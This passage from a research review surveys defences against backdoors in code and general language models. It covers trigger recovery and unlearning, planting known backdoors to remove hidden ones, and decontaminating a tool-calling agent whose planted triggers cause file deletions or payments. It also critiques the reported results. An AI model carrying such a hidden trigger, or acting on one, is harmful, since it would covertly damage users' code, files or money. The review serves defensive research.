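The next step is unlearning, which means further training meant to break the link between the trigger and its target. Let L be the model's loss, (x, y) a clean sample with its correct label, x* a sample containing the recovered trigger, and y* the planted label. Training then minimises

average L(x, y) − average L(x*, y*).

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean code, and the second makes the planted label less likely when the trigger is present. Sun and colleagues changed only the last layer because retraining every layer lowered the model's accuracy.

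The table shows the success rates of three attacks before and after the repair, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. It covers two tasks, detecting defects and detecting clones (programs that do the same thing).

| Attack | Detecting defects | Detecting clones |
|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | 99.0%, 0.9% | 100%, 4.7% |
| BadCode | 99.8%, 2.6% | 100%, 6.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.9%, 10.3% | 94.4%, 15.1% |

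Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data left the first two attacks working on at least 92% of inputs, so the recovered trigger was needed to remove them. The abstract gives the average accuracy loss in defect detection under BadCode as 0.01%, but the results table shows a loss of about 1.2 percentage points. The abstract probably reports a fraction as a percentage.

The repair was much less complete for code search, where the backdoors had moved a chosen piece of code from halfway down the results to about 10% of the way down. After the repair, the code was about 25% of the way down, so EliBadCode had undone a little over a third of the effect.

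The recovered triggers were only rough copies. In two CodeBERT tests, unlearning worked even though they were five or six single-character edits away from the real ten-character trigger. But when Sun and colleagues let the search use CodeBERT's whole vocabulary, it found nothing close enough to the real trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time after unlearning.

Each of these models had only one backdoor. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker wouldn't risk detection by planting several, although PLBART and CodeT5 models with seven trigger-target pairs already existed. EliBadCode returns one trigger for one label, so finding a second would take another search. If a defect detector had a backdoor for each of its two labels, perhaps neither label would stand out. Changing the last layer could also weaken other triggers with the same target, but we can't tell from experiments on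 models with one backdoor each.

### Unlearning one backdoor out of eight

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested whether unlearning one backdoor affects others in the same model. Its eight backdoors form four classes, with two behaviours in each:

- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing one of two fixed sentences
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

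The researchers planted several backdoors in each of six general language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They then trained each model to unlearn one backdoor at a time, using text in which that backdoor's trigger was followed by a normal continuation. They trained a control model on similar text without triggers.

In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. The other removals affected the French backdoor much less, and removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it nearly unchanged. The effects were mostly mutual, so removing the French backdoor also weakened the capitalisation ones. The control training had no such effect, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause.

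In every model, removing backdoors from other classes hardly affected the fixed sentences, whose success rates stayed near 100%, but removing a fixed sentence had some effect on other classes. The researchers suggest that the fixed-sentence class depends on a broader or more robust mechanism. Fixed outputs may also be easier to learn firmly, as static targets were in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's code models.

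To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. For every component of the model, they measured how far its output moved between the original model and the repaired one, on inputs containing a particular trigger. Let d(c) be the average movement of component c when the model unlearns that trigger's own backdoor, and d′(c) the movement when it unlearns a different one. The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, is

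CASD = Σ over all components c of |d′(c) − d(c)|.

In an invented example, unlearning the French backdoor moves three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Unlearning German moves them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a CASD of 0.2. Unlearning a fixed sentence moves them by 0.1, 0 and 0.6, which gives a CASD of 1.2. The German removal is therefore closer than the fixed-sentence removal to a successful removal of French.

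When CASD was low, the remaining success rate tended to be low too. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked more like a threshold than a straight line, since a backdoor usually kept working until CASD fell below a critical value and then quickly stopped.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each removal contributes many points, one for each stage of training, and both measures tend to fall as training continues. CASD also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two different changes can have a distance of zero. For the larger Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 under an alternative measure of movement. A defender also can't calculate CASD for a hidden backdoor, because doing so requires unlearning that backdoor first.

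All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so a model could have learned to ignore any such sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and survived. The researchers tested a different kind of trigger only once, when they gave the positive backdoor an emoji. Removing the positive backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive one.

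The Gaperon results are useful because they involve backdoors from different stages of training. The model's makers had planted the language backdoors during pre-training, and the researchers added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor still weakened the language ones, and removing the language ones weakened the lower-case one. The researchers propose that a defender could plant known backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of removing unknown ones too, but they don't test this with a trigger hidden from the defender.

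### Installing a backdoor in order to remove it

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested a similar defence. The defender trains two known triggers into a suspect model, both with a harmless reply, and then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. In three general-purpose models, each with one hidden backdoor, the hidden backdoor's average success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6%. Lin and colleagues explain that the new reply partly overwrites the old one, so the hidden trigger starts to produce the harmless reply too, and the second step then removes that reply for all the triggers together.

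Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested three hidden backdoors at once. Their triggers were a random string, a writing style and a sentence structure, and each made a general-purpose model answer harmful requests. The defender added a fourth backdoor with a known trigger and the same effect, then trained the model to refuse when it saw that trigger. The table gives success rates before and after the refusal training.

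| Model | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8%, 0% | 96.0%, 3.0% | 65.7%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7%, 0% | 89.9%, 4.0% | 56.6%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6%, 2.0% | 87.9%, 2.0% | 60.6%, 1.0% |

Some of this improvement could have come from teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, which doesn't require a known backdoor. But in separate tests on Llama with one hidden backdoor, fine-tuning on refusals alone left success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three kinds of trigger, compared with at most 7% for the full method.

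The clearest demonstration that one repair can remove several unknown triggers used three triggers with the same target behaviour, which is probably the easiest case. The defender also had to know what that behaviour was. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a known backdoor that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove a hidden one for harmful requests.

### Four outcomes in a tool-calling agent

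*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps of this defence separately. The agent, Qwen3-8B, is a general-purpose model that handled files, emails and payments through software tools in a simulated environment. The hidden backdoor, A, linked a feature such as the user's location, network address or language to an unwanted action, such as deleting a file. The defender then installed backdoor B, which had a different trigger and action, and afterwards unlearned it.

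B didn't install properly in 15 of the 115 experiments. Huang and colleagues sorted the other 100 into four groups by what had happened to A after the first step, before any unlearning.

| Outcome | What A's trigger does after B's installation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | A's action almost never occurs, and the model usually doesn't report the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | A's action almost never occurs, but the model still reports the trigger and may perform B's action | 19 |
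| Partly preserved | A's action still occurs some of the time | 10 |
| Persistent | A's action occurs at least half the time | 15 |

The researchers could tell the first two outcomes apart because the poisoned examples had also taught the model to write a short phrase when it detected a trigger. Judged only by whether A's original action still happens, the first step was more effective than it appears from the 56%, because that action had almost disappeared in 75 of the 100 cases.

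"Rerouted" is a slightly misleading name for the second group, because A's trigger produced B's action at least half the time in only eight of its 19 cases. In a few of the 56 "erased" cases, the phrase had disappeared but A's trigger produced B's action.

Rerouting would do little harm if B's response were harmless, as it is meant to be in this defence. In these experiments, however, B's action came from the same list of mostly damaging actions as A's, so a rerouted trigger could still cause damage.

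Backdoor A never fully persisted when its trigger was of the same type as B's, for example when both were languages. A defender doesn't know A's type, so they can't tell which type of B would match it. Only locations and languages had more than one trigger, and triggers of the same type also shared the phrase that the model wrote on noticing them. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside this experiment.

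Survival also depended on which language model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the installation of B and planted them again using examples from a different model. The replanted backdoors worked just as well at first, but installing B now erased four of the five. Two backdoors with the same trigger, action and initial success rate can therefore respond differently to the same repair.

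In the second step, the defender unlearned B in one of two ways. The first taught the agent to do the user's task and ignore B's trigger, which left A's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. The second taught the agent to report the trigger, decline the unwanted action and then do the task, which left A's success rate below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first step. However, A hadn't fully persisted in an unusually large share of the runs they list, so these runs provide weaker evidence about backdoors that were still strong.

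### Two to four backdoors in the same agent

Huang and colleagues also planted two, three or four backdoors together. Thirty of the 37 backdoors planted this way met their standard for a successful installation, which was a success rate of at least 95% and a false trigger rate below 5%. The other seven were weaker from the start.

In models that held several backdoors, installing another, unrelated one erased the original backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for backdoors planted alone. The researchers suggest that backdoors planted together reinforce one another. Those backdoors were installed more weakly, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because weaker backdoors should be easier to erase. But the 78 cases come from a much smaller number of models, so they aren't independent. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly preserved, and few kept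 their original action at full strength.

The difference matters more when a defender needs to remove every backdoor. If four backdoors each had an independent 36% chance of being erased, all four would disappear less than 2% of the time. If each had a 56% chance, all four would disappear about 10% of the time.

Unlearning the new backdoor helped considerably. In models where at least one original backdoor had survived the first step, the originals' success rates were below 5% afterwards in 19 of 21 cases, though some of those 19 may already have been inactive before the unlearning.

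In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor without installing a new one. This always removed the chosen backdoor and also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models.

| Backdoors per model | Models | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |

Repairing a model with one correct trigger also removed a particular other backdoor 87% of the time (52 of 60 cases), but a defender needs to know how often the whole model ends up clean. The researchers started a repair from each of the 27 backdoors in these nine models, and the eight cases where another backdoor survived must have come from between six and eight of those 27 repairs. So about a quarter of the repairs left at least one working backdoor, even though each started from a correct trigger.

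Unlearning the backdoor triggered by a network address did the least to remove the others. In one model, a backdoor triggered by French still worked every time afterwards. The defender could not have predicted this from the success rate of the removed backdoor, which was zero in every case.

### BackFlush

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar repair that doesn't use a known trigger. The defender teaches the suspect model additional ordinary material, in this case science questions, and then makes the model unlearn it. Unlearning the questions is expected to disrupt hidden backdoors as well.

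In the version that works best, the defender records the model's average internal vector h₀ for the science questions and then trains the model to turn it around. With h as the current vector, the unlearning loss is

1 − cos(h, −h₀).

This value starts at 2, when h equals h₀, and reaches 0 when h points in the opposite direction. Training on ordinary questions and answers continues at the same time to protect the model's other abilities. The researchers prefer this method to maximising the model's error on the science questions because it preserves watermarks that the model's owner may have planted.

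In three general models, BackFlush reduced average attack success from 93–99% to 1% or less. The defence from Lin and colleagues left it at 13–27% in the same tests. With four kinds of trigger together (typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns), BackFlush reduced average success from 98.7% to 1.0%. If that average weights the four kinds equally, no kind could still have had a success rate above about 4%.

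Problems in *BackFlush* make these results hard to rely on. Its text describes Llama and Qwen models with about one billion weights, while the results table lists models with eight billion and seven billion. More seriously, three pairs of figures for backdoored models before repair match averages in Lin and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, although *BackFlush* reports them for three kinds of trigger and Lin and colleagues report them for three different models. A coincidence is very unlikely, so the breakdown by trigger needs an independent check. The comparison also lacks plain fine-tuning on the same clean data, which would show how much the science questions contribute.

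BackFlush includes a detection method too. Rachapudi and colleagues noticed that a model which already has backdoors learns another one more easily. The defender therefore begins to plant a test backdoor in both the suspect model and a clean one, and compares their losses at the start. The suspect model counts as backdoored if

loss of clean model − loss of suspect model > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the defender chooses. The researchers report that the gap stayed about the same whether the suspect model held one backdoor or more than nine. If so, the method could detect heavily backdoored models without stopping to search for each trigger, but it couldn't tell a defender how many backdoors there are.

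The test used only Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers also drew the original backdoors and the test backdoor from the same set of artificial trigger-target pairs, using separate parts of the set for each. The suspect model may have handled the test backdoor more easily because it had already been trained on similar pairs. An attacker's backdoor could be quite different from the defender's, and harmless fine-tuning could also lower the starting loss. The method would need trials on unfamiliar backdoors and on clean models with varied training before anyone could trust a fixed threshold.

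### Recognition without execution

To act on a trigger, a model has to detect it and then produce the target. A repair can break only the second step. The attack success rate would then be zero, but the model would still distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones.

Huang and colleagues observed this directly when they taught the agent to report B's trigger and decline the action. All three models they checked stopped taking the action but still reported the trigger every time. This shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but it doesn't show that recognition tends to survive by itself, because the training had explicitly taught the model to keep reporting the trigger. The rerouted backdoors are better evidence that it does. After B was installed, the model still recognized A's trigger in at least half of the test inputs in each of those 19 cases, though nobody had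 trained it to do so.

The researchers also checked whether a repaired model that behaved normally still recognised A's trigger internally. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that each layer's activity makes more likely in the output. When the input contained the trigger, words related to the backdoor still appeared among the top ten in some middle layers, although the final layers favoured a normal reply.

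That example is suggestive but hard to interpret, because before the repair the same lens had also shown prominent trigger-related words for a harmless network address that didn't activate the backdoor. The words may therefore reflect the model's general attention to network addresses, which its training had encouraged, rather than recognition of the trigger. A stronger test would compare triggered and ordinary inputs across many repaired models.

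EliBadCode gives another reason to expect such traces. It changes only the last layer, so every earlier layer still responds to the trigger exactly as before. If a user later replaces or retrains the last layer for another task, that response is still available to it. None of these studies tested whether this would restore a backdoor, but Li and colleagues found that a weakened backdoor in an image classifier can recover during later training.

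A small test can also measure a rate of zero when a backdoor still works some of the time. Huang and colleagues tested most of their banking triggers on only 16 tasks each. A backdoor that still works 17% of the time would fail on all 16 about one time in 20. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts, which by the same standard can't rule out a true rate of 3%, and even that would be a serious risk in an agent that can transfer money.

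### Applying this to code models

All of these methods except EliBadCode were tested on general models. The evidence on repairing code models with several backdoors is older or narrower. Resetting PLBART's last layers stopped its insertion backdoors but not its deletion backdoors, and restoring layers in CodeGen stopped its backdoors only when there was a clean adapter to compare against.

EliBadCode doesn't transfer easily to a model that writes code, because it tries every label in turn and a code generator has no short list of possible outputs. Sun and colleagues repaired StarCoderBase-1B, which was designed to write code, but they used it for classification and search. For a generator, the defender could recover a planted output with a scanner such as CodeScan, then train the model to write a secure alternative in the same places. That might also disable triggers the defender never found,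 provided they lead to the same insecure line.

In the eight-backdoor study, fixed sentences survived when the model unlearned other kinds of behaviour. Many planted vulnerabilities are similar, since they are a fixed line of code. Installing and then removing a convenient backdoor, such as one that changes the language of comments, may therefore have no effect on a planted insecure line. Iwahana and colleagues' results also suggest choosing a known backdoor with the same purpose as the hidden one. It isn't clear how close the match has to be for code. One known backdoor that makes the model write insecure code might be enough, or each type of vulnerability might need its own.

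The type of trigger could also matter. CodeGen adapters trained on one structural trigger often responded almost as strongly to others, so unlearning one might weaken the rest. The comment triggers overlapped much less and might need separate repairs. Researchers could test this by unlearning one trigger at a time in the existing adapters and measuring the response to all the others, as *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* did with text.

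Such a test should also check that the repaired model still writes good code. Most of the studies above measured general knowledge, conversation or the completion of an agent's tasks, which could miss damage to programming ability. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) offers a better design. Its model writes secure or insecure code depending on the year in its system prompt. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the evaluation uses a programming language held out from the defender's training, and a separate test covers harmless coding tasks. The model has one backdoor, but the design would work with several if researchers reported each one's success rate.
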